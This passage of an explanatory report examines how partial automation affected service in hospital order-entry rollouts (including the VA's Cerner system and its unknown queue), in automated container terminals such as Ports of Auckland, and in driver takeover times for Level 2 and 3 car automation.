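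Their explanation is that the new system delayed treatment in the first minutes after a child arrived. With paper, staff who knew that a very sick child was on the way could write the orders and prepare the drugs in advance. The new system did not accept orders until the child had arrived and been registered. Each order then took about ten clicks and one to two minutes, compared with a few seconds by hand. Ordering six drugs for one child therefore took six to twelve minutes, during which the doctor entering the orders could not work at the bedside.

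The hospital had also moved its intensive care drugs to the central pharmacy, so nurses could no longer take urgent ones from a supply on the unit and had to wait for a pharmacist to process the order. In this account, the added steps delayed urgent treatment, even though staff had not become less skilled.

Seattle's children's hospital introduced software from the same company, Cerner, about a year later. In *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006) compared deaths in its intensive care unit in the 13 months before and the 13 months after the switch, and found no increase. In *Decrease in Hospital-wide Mortality Rate After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, Longhurst, Parast and colleagues (2010) reported that the death rate fell at Stanford's children's hospital after it switched in 2007.

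| Hospital | Patients studied | Death rate before | Death rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals | 2.8% | 6.6% |
| Seattle | 2,533 children in intensive care | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| Stanford | about 97,500 discharges, whole hospital | 1.0% | 0.7% |

*Unadjusted rates. The Seattle difference is not statistically significant.*

The Seattle team had prepared order sets for intensive care. These are ready-made lists of the orders a common emergency requires, and a doctor can approve a whole set with a few clicks. Pittsburgh had no such sets for its intensive care unit when it switched, so doctors there entered each child's treatment one order at a time. Del Beccaro and colleagues credit their result to careful design and to the support staff received during the change. If they are right, the two hospitals used much the same software but differed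 in the number of steps between a child's arrival and the first drug.

The studies also differ in ways unrelated to preparation. Han and colleagues looked only at transferred children, the group most likely to be harmed by a delay on arrival. These children were a minority of the Seattle patients, so harm confined to them would have been hard to detect in the overall results. The five months after Pittsburgh's switch included a winter, when respiratory infections fill children's hospitals, while the comparison period covered a full year. Adjusting for how ill the children were removes some of this difference, but perhaps not all of it. Because Pittsburgh changed its software and its drug supply together, nobody can say how many of the extra deaths either change would have caused alone.

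At Stanford, the adjusted 20 percent fall in mortality has a confidence interval of 0.8 to 40 percent, so the true effect could be close to nothing. Longhurst and colleagues estimate that the hospital had 36 fewer deaths than expected over 18 months. But their baseline covers almost seven years, and other improvements at the hospital over that time could explain some of the fall.

Han and colleagues stopped counting after five months, so their study cannot show whether Pittsburgh's death rate came back down.

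### How long the fall lasts

Sampling errors at several dates can show how error rates change after a hospital adopts a new system. Shulman, Singer and colleagues (2005), in *Medication errors*, followed a 22-bed intensive care unit in London that moved from handwritten prescriptions to computerized order entry. The unit's pharmacist recorded errors before the change and then 2, 10, 25 and 37 weeks after it. Errors fell from 6.7 percent of handwritten prescriptions to 4.8 percent of computerized ones, and the rate kept falling over time. The kinds of error also changed. A few of the computerized prescriptions could have caused permanent harm or death if staff had given the drug, which helps to explain why it still mattered that people checked prescriptions after they were entered.

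Many hospitals now switch from one electronic system to another, and their staff have to unlearn the old one. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*, a review of such switches, found only seven publications that measured patient safety. At one large academic health system, reports of medication safety problems among children rose fivefold after the switch, then returned to their earlier level within about three months. Staff may report more problems when they distrust a new system, so the true rise in errors could be smaller.

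At the Weill Cornell medical centre in New York, prescribing errors were highest before the switch and fell over the next two years. The use of unsafe abbreviations, one type of error, rose at first and then fell as the hospital kept adjusting the software. Intermountain, a health system with many hospitals, saw no common pattern across its sites on ten safety measures. This is consistent with the result depending more on how each site prepares than on the product.

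Each of these studies covers a single organisation, and a hospital may be more inclined to publish such a study when the results are striking. *Adverse Inpatient Outcomes During the Transition to a New Electronic Health Record System* (Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena, 2016) compared 17 American hospitals that switched on a known date in 2011 or 2012 with 399 others in the same areas. It used the records of patients on Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers people over 65, from the 90 days before and after each switch. Deaths within 30 days of admission rose from 6.74 to 7.15 percent at the switching hospitals, but deaths, readmissions and safety events did not change significantly relative to the other hospitals.

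With about 26,000 admissions after the switch, the Medicare study would easily have detected a doubling of deaths like Pittsburgh's across the whole hospital. It could not rule out a rise of a few percent, and it could miss a large rise in a small group, such as emergency patients who need several drugs at once. It also included no children. The two results are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that switching is usually safe for the average older patient in the first three months but can still make care dangerous for some patients in some hospitals.

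In *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality After Systems Have Time to Mature*, Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein (2018) followed more than three thousand American hospitals from 2008 to 2013 and counted the functions in each hospital's record system, such as order entry or electronic nursing notes. At the start, each function was associated with a death rate 0.11 percentage points higher. Each year after that, the same function was associated with a fall of 0.09 points, so the initial disadvantage disappeared in a little over a year. Each function that hospitals added during the study was associated with a fall of 0.21 points a year. Small and non-teaching hospitals accounted for most of the gains.

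These are associations, and hospitals that buy many functions early differ from others in wealth, size and the patients they attract. In *Electronic Health Records and Quality of Care*, Yanamadala, Morrison and colleagues (2016) found that, across six states, patients in hospitals with full electronic records had lower rates of death, readmission and complications than those in hospitals with partial records or none. The advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences between the patients and the hospitals.

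In this literature, the comparison of full, partial and no electronic records comes closest to testing whether partial automation is the worst option, and it provides no evidence that it is. However, only 3.5 percent of the patients were in hospitals with no electronic records, so the evidence on all-paper hospitals is limited.

### The Veterans Affairs rollout

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides health care to more than nine million veterans at about 170 medical centres. Its record system, VistA, is more than 30 years old and already carried orders electronically, so replacing it meant moving from one partly automated system to another. Harris (2026) recounts in *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* that VA abandoned three attempts to modernise VistA after 2001. Harris directs technology audits at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programmes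 for Congress.

In 2017 VA decided to buy Cerner's commercial system, which the military was already installing, so that soldiers' records would follow them into civilian life. Oracle bought Cerner in 2022. By early 2025 VA had committed about $13.8 billion to the programme, and a 2022 estimate put the full cost, including 15 years of upkeep, at $49.8 billion.

The first site, the Mann-Grandstaff medical centre in Spokane, Washington, moved to the new system on October 24, 2020. Four days later, a radiology technician reported missing orders after patients asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. Cerner's service desk investigated the next day and found more than 2,000 lost orders. Staff had created them while retyping radiology orders from the old system into the new one, but the fault extended well beyond the switch between systems.

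#### Orders that nobody received

*The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the Department of Veterans Affairs' independent Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), explains how the software misdirected orders. A doctor who ordered a test or a follow-up visit had to choose from a drop-down list of every location in the facility, including ones that the software had not matched to that kind of order. If the doctor chose one of those, the system accepted the signature and showed the order as complete, but sent it to a holding place called the unknown queue.

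The doctor had no reason to look for an order that appeared to have gone through, and the clinic that should have received it did not know it existed. Until March 2022, staff could not list the undelivered orders themselves and relied on a Cerner employee to send them a list each day. A VA leader compared this to a post office that stuffs undeliverable mail behind a bush instead of returning it. Between October 2020 and June 2021, the system failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders at Spokane, or over 40 a day. About 77 percent were for radiology, mostly X-rays, and the rest included specialist appointments, heart tests and referrals.

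In the terms of the models above, this is a loss at the handover, and it also adds a step. For each stranded order, staff had to open the patient's chart, judge how urgent the order was, cancel it and enter it again with a matching location. One facility leader told the inspectors that the work caused burnout because staff had to be constantly vigilant and do the same job twice.

Doctors had made the same kind of mistake with VistA, but an expert on that system told the inspectors that it warned doctors about an invalid order and would not let them sign it. VistA had caught a common mistake when it was easiest to fix, and the new software let it through.

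Clinicians at VA's health administration made 1,286 assessments of what had happened to the patients and found 149 cases of harm. They rated two as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. VA OIG reported these figures without checking them independently.

In one of the major cases, an order for psychiatric follow-up for a homeless patient at risk of suicide went into the queue, and nobody booked the appointment. The patient later called a crisis line with a plan to kill himself and was hospitalized. Another patient, who had uncontrolled diabetes, waited 14 months to see a pharmacist. The reviewers rated that case as minor because it caused no injury and required no extra care.

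Responding to the draft report, VA's deputy secretary blamed most unfulfilled orders on human error, argued that the count should exclude the radiology orders, and asked for a comparison with unfulfilled orders under VistA. The inspectors answered that if a system accepts an invalid order and confirms it as sent, the system caused the failure, even if a user clicked on the wrong line. They refused the comparison because VistA did not send signed orders to such a queue.

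That answer settles the question for this one fault, but it does not show how many orders went astray for other reasons before and after the switch. The 149 cases therefore show that the new system harmed patients, but not whether care as a whole was less safe than under VistA. A total for both systems would have been useful, and the department was right to want one, even if it aimed to play down the harm.

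The two sides also disagreed about who had known about the queue. The inspectors found that Cerner customers had discussed it on the company's help forum as early as 2014, but saw no sign that Cerner had given VA usable information about it before Spokane switched. Cerner produced a document saying that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020, but that leader told the inspectors that they had never heard of it.

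Cerner removed the unmatched locations from the list in September 2021 and added a warning for doctors in February 2022, 16 months after the first report of the fault. In June 2022 the head of the programme told the inspectors that the work was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average, but the inspectors checked that morning and found 522.

#### The two pauses

The queue was one of many faults. A patient safety team that visited Spokane in 2021 listed 60 concerns. The VA's inspector general (VA OIG) also received complaints about care coordination after the switch and sorted them into eight categories. VA OIG (2022) told Congress that it had issued five reports that year on the system's effects on patients and staff.

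In testimony two years later, VA OIG (2024) described medication lists that did not reliably show staff's updates at the patient's next appointment. The next doctor prescribes from the list, so the error can carry over into new prescriptions.

VA reviewed the programme in 2021 and paused new deployments while it worked on the problems. It then switched four more sites to the new system in four months: Walla Walla in March 2022, Columbus in April, and Roseburg and White City in June. According to VA OIG, leaders knew that users were still having difficulties when they decided to go ahead, and safety problems already found in Spokane were still present in Columbus more than a year later.

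VA postponed further deployments again after those in June, and in April 2023 it halted the rollout to fix problems at the five sites. The one exception was a centre in North Chicago, shared with the military, that switched in March 2024.

The system became more stable during this second pause. Ten months of the 2025 fiscal year passed without a systemwide outage, according to VA written testimony quoted by Healthcare Dive. But GAO reported that users were still generally dissatisfied in the department's 2024 surveys, four years after Spokane switched. GAO's *Electronic Health Records* (2025) described the improvements as incremental.

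The evidence shows a partial recovery at the first sites. Nextgov's *EHR restart was ‘phenomenal’ despite persistent challenges at initial sites* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Doug Collins, the secretary of veterans affairs, was still promising lawmakers that VA would go back and address the problems there.

#### The restart in 2026

VA resumed its rollout of the new system in April 2026 at four Michigan medical centres at once: Ann Arbor, Battle Creek, Detroit and Saginaw. VA's *The RoundUP* (2026), a department bulletin, reports more than 10,000 new users and over 200,000 veterans at these sites. Technicians moved 1.22 million active prescriptions into the system with a success rate above 99.5 percent, a good result that could still leave up to about 6,000 prescriptions for staff to find and correct by hand. The bulletin credits experienced users who helped their colleagues on the wards.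 It was written within days of the switch and has no figures on waiting times, errors or the number of patients seen.

More sites followed in Ohio, Kentucky, Indiana and Alaska, and VA reached its target of 13 in six months, compared with almost three and a half years for the first six. The Veterans of Foreign Wars, which had criticised the early deployments, found VA much better prepared this time, with more attention to training and to telling veterans what to expect (Orto, 2026, *Beyond Go-Live*).

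The measures of service so far come from VA itself. Its officials told auditors that the four Michigan sites generally meet their performance targets, which they take to mean that the sites serve veterans about as well as before the switch, according to GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, testimony from November 18, 2026. A survey of users was not yet complete. GAO had not assessed whether the performance measures were valid or the data reliable, according to EconoTimes' *VA Plans 26 EHR Deployments in 2027 as GAO Flags Scheduling Gaps* (2026).

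The department told Congress in April 2022 that it had no evidence of harm to any patient, several months after its own clinicians had briefed senior leaders on the harm from the queue.

If the Michigan figures are accurate, the fall there was much smaller than Spokane's or ended within months. There are several possible reasons, and the evidence does not show which ones mattered. The software had three more years of repairs, the staff had more help, the sites used standard procedures instead of designing their own, and Michigan's hospitals could draw on the experience of six earlier sites.

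Some of the older problems remain unresolved. GAO has made 18 recommendations since 2020, and VA had not fully carried out 16 of them as of December 2025, 14 as of August 2026 and 11 as of November. MeriTalk reported that 32 recommendations from the inspector general were also outstanding when the restart began. In *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims*, Oliverio (2026) reports a former Oracle employee's allegation that she lost her job for warning supervisors that poor training and unresolved clinical problems could put veterans at risk.

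VA plans to switch 26 more medical centres in 2027, starting with four in Wisconsin and Michigan in January, and to finish all 170 by November 2031. That would leave about 125 centres to switch in less than four years after 2027, or more than 30 a year. The department does not yet have a complete schedule for all the work involved.

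## Automated container terminals

A container terminal is the part of a port where ships, trucks and trains exchange steel boxes of standard size. Its chain of work is easier to measure than a hospital's, because every box goes through much the same steps and operators count how many boxes each crane moves in an hour. Researchers can also compare terminals that have automated the chain to different degrees. No all-machine chain exists, since every terminal still needs people for some of the work. The all-human chain also uses machines, because staff at a conventional terminal drive cranes and trucks.

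### From the ship to the truck

When a ship brings in a container, dockworkers first undo the rods that fasten it down. A quay crane, the tall crane at the water's edge, lifts it ashore, and workers remove the twist-locks, the metal fittings that join one container to the next. A vehicle carries the container to the yard, where another crane stacks it. It may stay there for days until a trucker comes for it. A clerk at the gate checks the truck and the container number, the yard crane loads the container, and the trucker drives out. Some terminals use straddle carriers, tall vehicles that drive over a container, pick it up, carry it and stack it, so one driver does the work of both the vehicle and the yard crane.

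The inventory in Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025* (2025) sorts automated terminals into three groups:

| Step | Conventional | Semi-automated | Fully automated | Completely automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quay crane | Operator in the cab | Operator in the cab | Operator in the cab | Remote operator or software |
| Quay to yard | Driver | Driver | Driverless vehicle | Driverless vehicle |
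| Stacking in the yard | Operator in the cab | Automated crane | Automated crane | Automated crane |

In 2025, 76 of the world's roughly 850 main terminals had some automation of this kind, and 50 of those were semi-automated. Even a terminal classed as "fully automated" in this scheme still has quay crane operators, and an automated yard crane may still need someone in an office to guide a container through the last few inches.

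Terminals usually automate the gate first, but gate automation does not count towards these categories. According to GAO's *Port Infrastructure* (2024), all ten of the largest American container ports have at least one terminal with automated gates or similar tracking technology, while only four have automated equipment for moving containers. Gate systems are cheap and fit the existing site. Cameras read the numbers on the truck and the container, and at some terminals a clerk in an office confirms them. Most of the people GAO interviewed said this kind of technology had improved performance, but they did not say the same of automated cranes and vehicles.

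### How one misplaced box can stop a crane

Suppose a quay crane unloads a box every two minutes, and five driverless vehicles serve it. Each vehicle takes ten minutes for the round trip, so together they just keep up with the crane. Then the yard crane stops because a box is in a slot that the records show as empty. Loaded vehicles queue at the yard crane, and within ten minutes the quay crane has no empty vehicle left and stops too, although the fault is at the other end of the terminal.

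A conventional terminal has the same chain of steps, but a driver who finds the slot occupied can put the box in the next row and radio the clerk. Software can do this only if its designers foresaw the case. *The future of automated ports*, a 2018 article by the consultancy McKinsey, argues that automated ports, unlike conventional ones, cannot contain a problem at the step where it arises. Many operators told McKinsey that such exceptions were the greatest obstacle to raising productivity. More than 60 percent of the operators surveyed attributed a large number of exceptions to ports automating their old procedures without simplifying them first.

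A few of the people GAO interviewed said that rain or fog can block the view of a crane's cameras and sensors when an operator in the cab could still see well enough to work.

A late ship slows a terminal by disrupting the order of its container stacks. To reach a box, a crane must first move the ones on top of it. If truckers come for boxes in random order, a box in a full stack of three has one other above it on average, and a box in a stack of four has 1.5. A terminal that goes from three high to four therefore fits a third more boxes on the same land, but needs an average of 2.5 lifts to deliver a box instead of two. Automated cranes can make up much of this loss by rearranging the stacks in quiet hours, so that the boxes due to leave first are on top. If a ship comes in two days late, its boxes are still on top of the next ship's, and the cranes have to rearrange the stacks again during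 busy hours.

This is one reason steady traffic suits automation best. A 2021 report by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, concluded that terminals with guaranteed volumes suit high levels of automation, while those with fluctuating volumes do better with less, according to the trade magazine Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021). The Forum therefore considers transshipment terminals, which mostly move containers from one ship to another, poor candidates for automation. One of GAO's interviewees argued the opposite, because ship-to-ship work is simpler and involves no trucks or trains, and officials in Singapore said their large transshipment business was a key reason for automating. Both arguments can be right, because transshipment avoids the irregular arrival of trucks but makes the terminal more dependent on ships,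 which are also irregular.

### What automation does to cost, speed, space and reliability

Claims about whether port automation works often mix up measures that move in different directions. Automation does best on operating cost. In a 2017 McKinsey survey, more than 40 people, including port managers, equipment suppliers and academics, reported that operating expenses at automated ports fall by 15 to 35 percent, compared with the 25 to 55 percent they had expected. But the operator also has to pay for the equipment. McKinsey estimates that a newly built automated terminal needs operating expenses 25 percent below a conventional one's to justify the investment, and that the return on capital at some automated ports is up to a percentage point below the industry's usual 8 percent. The International Transport Forum found that the effect on total handling cost depends on local wages and on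 how much labour the machines replace. A few American ports and operators told GAO that recovering the cost could take 10 to 20 years or more, by which time the equipment would be worn out.

Automation most often disappoints on speed. Productivity fell by 7 to 15 percent in McKinsey's survey, and respondents thought fully automated ports in particular were less productive than conventional ones. One executive put quay crane speeds in the low 20s of moves an hour at fully automated terminals, compared with the high 30s at many conventional ones. These are the impressions of a few dozen people, collected nine years ago by a firm that advises ports on automation.

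Much of the debate still relies on numbers from McKinsey's old survey. Transport Topics' *Port Automation Hurts Economy, Says Study Funded by Longshore Union* reports that an American union's study credited the International Transport Forum with finding productivity 7 to 15 percent lower at automated ports. McKinsey gave the same range, so the figure probably comes from its survey and not from a second measurement. The Forum's own review of 53 partly automated terminals reached the milder conclusion that automated ports are "generally not more productive than their conventional counterparts", and that location, size, organisation and specialisation matter more than automation.

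If the survey is right about fully automated terminals, ports do not fit the idea that a service gets worse when partly automated and recovers once machines do most of the steps. Terminals that automated only the yard have lost less speed than those that also removed the drivers. But even the fully automated terminals in the survey kept people at the quay crane, so they were still partly automated, with more handovers between software and people at the busiest point.

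GAO searched for studies published since 2018 and for data on the effects of automation, but found too few studies to draw broad conclusions and no usable data. It relied instead on interviews with 34 port authorities, operators and other stakeholders. Most said that automation can increase capacity and efficiency. A few said that the equipment moves boxes more slowly than conventional machines, and two operators, one American and one foreign, said that theirs was still slower after several years, which they had not expected. The time staff need to learn a new system might explain a slow first year, but is unlikely to explain slowness that lasts several years.

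An automated terminal can be slower per crane and still handle more cargo, because automated cranes stack boxes closer together. *Terminal Automation in Southern California* (2022) reports that traffic per acre at two automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach was 44 percent higher than at the ports' other terminals. It is the Pacific Maritime Association's summary of a study commissioned by the association, which represents West Coast port employers. For a port with no room to grow, the extra traffic per acre may matter more than a few crane moves an hour.

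Shipping lines care most about the time a ship spends in port, which is where the evidence on automation is thinnest. The World Bank ranks ports on this measure, and Shanghai's Yangshan came first for 2022 and 2023. Yangshan includes a large automated terminal, but most of its berths are conventional and the ranking covers the whole port, so the result cannot show what automation contributed. Tsagkaris and Moschovou (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on the Efficiency of Port Container Terminals*, tried to isolate the effect statistically for 20 Mediterranean ports. They scored each port on how much traffic it handled with its land and equipment compared with the best performers, then tested whether an index of automation predicted the score. More automation did not necessarily predict a better score. The number of containers per ship call, which reflects the size of the ships, mattered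 more. With only 20 ports, the analysis could easily miss a modest benefit or harm.

Work at automated ports is more predictable from hour to hour because shift changes and other human interruptions matter less. But some people GAO interviewed, including the manager of a terminal that performs well, said the equipment breaks down more often. Safety appears to improve where automation removes people from the yard. One operator told GAO that its terminal used to have two or three injuries a month and had none in the months after it installed automated yard cranes. However, the International Transport Forum found little robust data on whether automation improves workers' safety overall.

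Managers of automated terminals give a more favourable account. Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis (2022), in *Container Terminal Automation*, identified 62 automated terminals worldwide and got answers from 32. Knatz and colleagues found that most of the benefits these operators had expected did materialise. These managers know their terminals better than McKinsey's respondents did, but they were judging their own employers' investment, and terminals that gave up on automation were less likely to be on the list.

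### Ports of Auckland

In 2016 Ports of Auckland, which is owned by the city's council, decided to automate part of its container terminal. It had won an award as the best seaport in Oceania that year. It wanted to grow, but public opposition and a court case had blocked its plans to reclaim land from the harbour. It ordered 27 driverless straddle carriers that could stack boxes four high instead of three, and expected annual capacity to rise from 900,000 twenty-foot units to at least 1.6 million.

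The plan divided the work reasonably. People would keep driving the straddle carriers under the quay cranes, where speed matters most, and machines would stack the containers and load the trucks. The risk was in the transition, which the chief executive, Tony Gibson, compared to having heart surgery while playing tennis. The port had no spare land and intended to rebuild the terminal while ships kept arriving.

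The most detailed account is *Lessons in Failure* (Haworth and Smith, 2023), commissioned by the International Transport Workers' Federation, which represents unions. Haworth and Smith oppose the project, but many of their figures come from the port's own annual reports. The port estimated that digging trenches and laying new pavement cut the terminal's capacity by about 20 percent in 2018, before any driverless machine had served a ship. In 2019 the port split the terminal into an automated yard, on about a third of the land, and a manual yard on the rest. The software repeatedly froze the whole fleet, and the port never tested more than six machines at once.

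Driverless carriers began to serve ships in September 2020. By the following March they had handled about 50,000 boxes, while the whole port had moved some 650,000 in the nine months since the launch. In operational updates from 2020 to 2022, the automated yard was usually less than half full, and the manual yard was close to or above its limit. Ships queued outside, some for as long as 18 days. If the automated third of the terminal was 40 percent full and the rest was full, a fifth of the terminal was empty while they waited. The manual yard had become the bottleneck, and the automated yard could not relieve it because the machines serving its spare space were too slow or out of service.

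The quay cranes, which people still operated, also slowed from about 36 moves an hour in the year to June 2018 to 25 in the year to June 2021, a fall of 31 percent. Each box needs more lifts in a crowded yard, and the cranes have to wait for the straddle carriers. By late 2020 the port was also short of 50 to 80 workers, after it had frozen hiring and the threat of redundancy had encouraged people to leave. The remaining drivers came under pressure to make up for the machines. Injuries that required time off work tripled between 2018 and 2021, and three workers died between 2018 and 2022. No automated machine caused the deaths directly. Haworth and Smith attribute them to managers who put speed before safety, and a judge found a systematic failure of safety culture in the first case.

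In June 2021 a software fault caused another driverless carrier to lose control and drive its container into others. The port took the machines out of service, and a year later a new board and chief executive cancelled the project. The company wrote off NZ$63.1 million, according to RNZ's *Ports of Auckland announces $10.3m full year loss*. The NZ Herald reported that the port told the council the wider terminal project had cost NZ$330 million. That figure includes a new wharf and cranes that the port still uses.

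Gibson and the former chair, Liz Coutts, blame the pandemic and the attitude of the workforce. Closed borders did keep foreign specialists out of New Zealand, and crane speed fell most steeply, by about 20 percent, in the year to June 2021. But it had already fallen by 9 percent in the year to June 2019, before the pandemic, and Haworth and Smith point out that other New Zealand ports also had unionised staff and faced the pandemic but did not deteriorate in the same way.

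An independent review by Mark Binns, an infrastructure expert, held management responsible. It criticised the insufficient business case and the exclusion of senior managers from the choice of software, according to The Maritime Executive's *Review Finds Missteps in Failed Auckland Terminal Automation Project* (2022). Too few of the people who ran the terminal were on the project team. Binns also found that the acceptance tests had been made easier to pass, but could not establish why. The new chief executive, Roger Gray, told RNZ in *Ports of Auckland scraps $65m automation project* (2022) that the port had not rejected automation altogether and might reconsider it in a couple of years.

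By the standard of the four comparisons, Auckland is a strong case of service degradation. The service became slower, less safe and less available than with drivers alone, and it did not recover before the project ended. The case provides little evidence of how well the planned system would have worked, because the port never ran more than a fraction of it.

### New sites and working ones

Gray called the project a world first because Auckland was attempting a complex form of automation on a "brownfield" site, one already in use. Most automated terminals are on new sites, which two operators told GAO are easier to automate. The usual example of success is Rotterdam's Maasvlakte II, built on land reclaimed from the North Sea. Remotely operated quay cranes in Rotterdam can move up to 30 boxes an hour, compared with 25 to 28 for manual cranes, according to the newsletter article *Robots On the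 Loading Dock*. The article also reports a 40 percent gain over conventional terminals for Rotterdam's automated cranes, but its hourly figures imply a gain of only 7 to 20 percent, even using Rotterdam's maximum rate.

The contrast between new and existing sites has exceptions. GAO describes an American operator that spent ten years rebuilding its existing conventional terminals as a single automated one, with automated yard cranes and electric driverless vehicles. The operator's officials say the terminal is now the most productive in the country and has doubled its capacity. GAO does not name the operator, but the description fits the Long Beach Container Terminal. *U.S. Ports Take Baby Steps in Automation as Rest of the World* (Dillow and Rainwater, 2018) reports that APM Terminals ran an automated terminal with half the labour of its conventional one at the same port, but that the new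 automated terminal it opened in Virginia in 2007 did not show similar returns at first.

The American operator shut its terminal for a period during the rebuild, which took ten years. Auckland planned to finish in about three years, gave up a third of its yard for testing, and had to serve the same ships from the rest. A terminal that runs close to capacity cannot lose 20 or 30 percent of its space without queues, just as a reviewer with little spare time quickly builds up a backlog. So spare capacity during the cutover seems to be what matters. A new site has it because the old terminal keeps working until the new one is ready.

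Other differences could explain part of the contrast. The American operator had much more money and traffic to justify the work, and its success is self-reported. Auckland's driverless carriers also came into conflict with manned ones, and mixing the two is difficult anywhere. Port Technology (2026), a trade journal, summarises research in which driverless fleets do well in controlled areas but struggle with congestion and human drivers. It recommends that operators of existing terminals simulate routes and traffic rules before committing to changes on site.

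### The American dispute over jobs

American dockworkers have fought automation harder than most other dockworkers. Two unions represent them, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union on the West Coast and the International Longshoremen's Association on the East and Gulf Coasts. Harold Daggett, who leads the eastern union, sees automation as a pretext for eliminating jobs.

Employers respond that paid union hours at the two automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach rose 31.5 percent between 2015 and 2021, compared with 13.9 percent at the other terminals, according to the Pacific Maritime Association. The West Coast dockworkers' union commissioned a study that concluded automation at the same two terminals had eliminated nearly 5 percent of roughly 13,000 jobs, SupplyChainBrain reports.

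Both can be true. If a terminal doubles its traffic with 31.5 percent more hours, its workers have more work, but each box takes about a third less labour. Whether the port as a whole has more jobs depends on where the extra boxes came from. If the terminal took them from a conventional neighbour, that neighbour's dockworkers lost more hours than the automated terminal added. If the boxes would otherwise have gone to another coast, the port gained hours. The Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud*, a January 2025 briefing for Congress, notes that changes in trade volumes may outweigh any effect of automation on jobs.

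Automation was the last major issue in the eastern union's contract talks, after a three-day strike in October 2024. In February 2025, members ratified a six-year contract that runs through September 2030. It keeps an earlier ban on equipment that works without human involvement. Employers may introduce semi-automated equipment, such as yard cranes that a person guides only at the end of each move, but they must agree on staffing with the union, including a dockworker for each crane they add.

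The union can see the new contract as protection for its members, and employers can see it as permission to install denser yards. The contract also weakens the main financial argument for automation. Automation improves operating cost more consistently than any other measure, largely because terminals need fewer people. A few ports and operators had already told GAO that minimum staffing rules reduce their savings. Under the new contract, an eastern terminal has good reason to automate if it is short of land, but much less if it only wants to cut its wage bill.

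More yard capacity helps importers only if someone collects the containers. Several people GAO interviewed doubted that running a terminal around the clock would increase its traffic, because truckers do not want to come at all hours and warehouses close at night. Two of them warned, in a passage that S&P Global quotes, that terminals' gains will be lost further down the supply chain unless trucking and warehousing also speed up.

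## Driving and flying: handing control back to a person

In a partly automated car or aeroplane, a person and a machine share the single task of controlling the vehicle, whereas people and machines at a port mostly handle the same box at different times. Control passes between the person and the machine while the vehicle is moving, so each handover has a deadline, sometimes of only a few seconds. Unlike in hospitals and ports, researchers can compare people driving alone, people supervising a machine and machines driving alone, because all three use public roads and there are crash figures for each.

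### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering body that sets standards for the car industry, sorts driving automation into six levels:

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road all the time and corrects the system |
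| 3 | Does all the driving in set conditions | May look away, but must take over after an alert |
| 4 | Does all the driving in set conditions, with no supervision | Nothing |
| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Nothing (no such car exists yet) |

More than half the new models on sale in 2023 offered Level 2, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024), a research group that American insurers fund. Level 3 is very rare.

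Although levels 2 and 3 are adjacent, the driver's job differs substantially between them. A level 2 driver has to notice the system's mistakes, because the car may drift out of its lane without warning. A level 3 driver can watch a film, so the system has to detect that it is about to reach its limits and alert the driver in time to react. BMW announced in *Road to autonomous driving* that it was the first carmaker with approval to combine both levels in one car. Its drivers had to know which duties applied at any given moment.

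### How long people need to take over

To resume control, a driver has to notice the alert, work out what is happening, choose a response, put hands and feet back on the controls, and steer or brake. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of this process, with 4,556 participants. The average take-over time was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels about 90 metres. Averages for particular groups and situations ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

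Drivers holding a phone or tablet took 1.33 seconds longer to take back control than those who weren't. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to alerts that used sound or vibration than to alerts that only appeared on a screen, though few studies tested this. People were also one second faster the second time they took over in the same experiment. Drivers on real roads might go months between alerts, so their response times are probably closer to those of the slower first attempt.

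An average also hides the unusually slow cases. Two of the researchers, Martens and Zhang, warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that collisions come from these cases and that their analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

Designers have to decide how much warning to give. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that experimenters commonly allow seven seconds, which may be too short. In one experiment they summarise, older drivers who were reading took 4.3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. If the times followed a bell curve, about one driver in 14 would have needed more than seven seconds, and real take-over times have a longer tail of slow drivers than a bell curve does. (That situation was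 not urgent, and people take longer when they have longer.)

Drivers may treat a very early warning as a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest predicting how long a particular driver will need in a particular situation and adding a buffer. In the experiments they compared, the recommended warning left an average of six seconds beyond a take-over time of 2.65 seconds. To give that much warning at 120 km/h, the car would have to detect the problem almost 290 metres ahead.

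### When the driver is supposed to be watching

Drivers using Level 2 automation may get no alert before they need to take over. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. After the drivers had supervised a highly reliable system for 30 minutes, the car in front pulled out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. The researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object.

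A later analysis of the same 76 drivers showed that only those with high trust in the system had crashed, and that making drivers keep their hands on the wheel did not help. A camera that checks where a driver is looking would not have caught the problem either, because the drivers who crashed saw the obstacle and apparently expected the car to deal with it. In another experiment, drivers did not have to watch the system, which warned them shortly before a hazard came into view, and all of them resumed control.

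*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants. Drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things when a level 2 system was on, but their mental workload did not change significantly.

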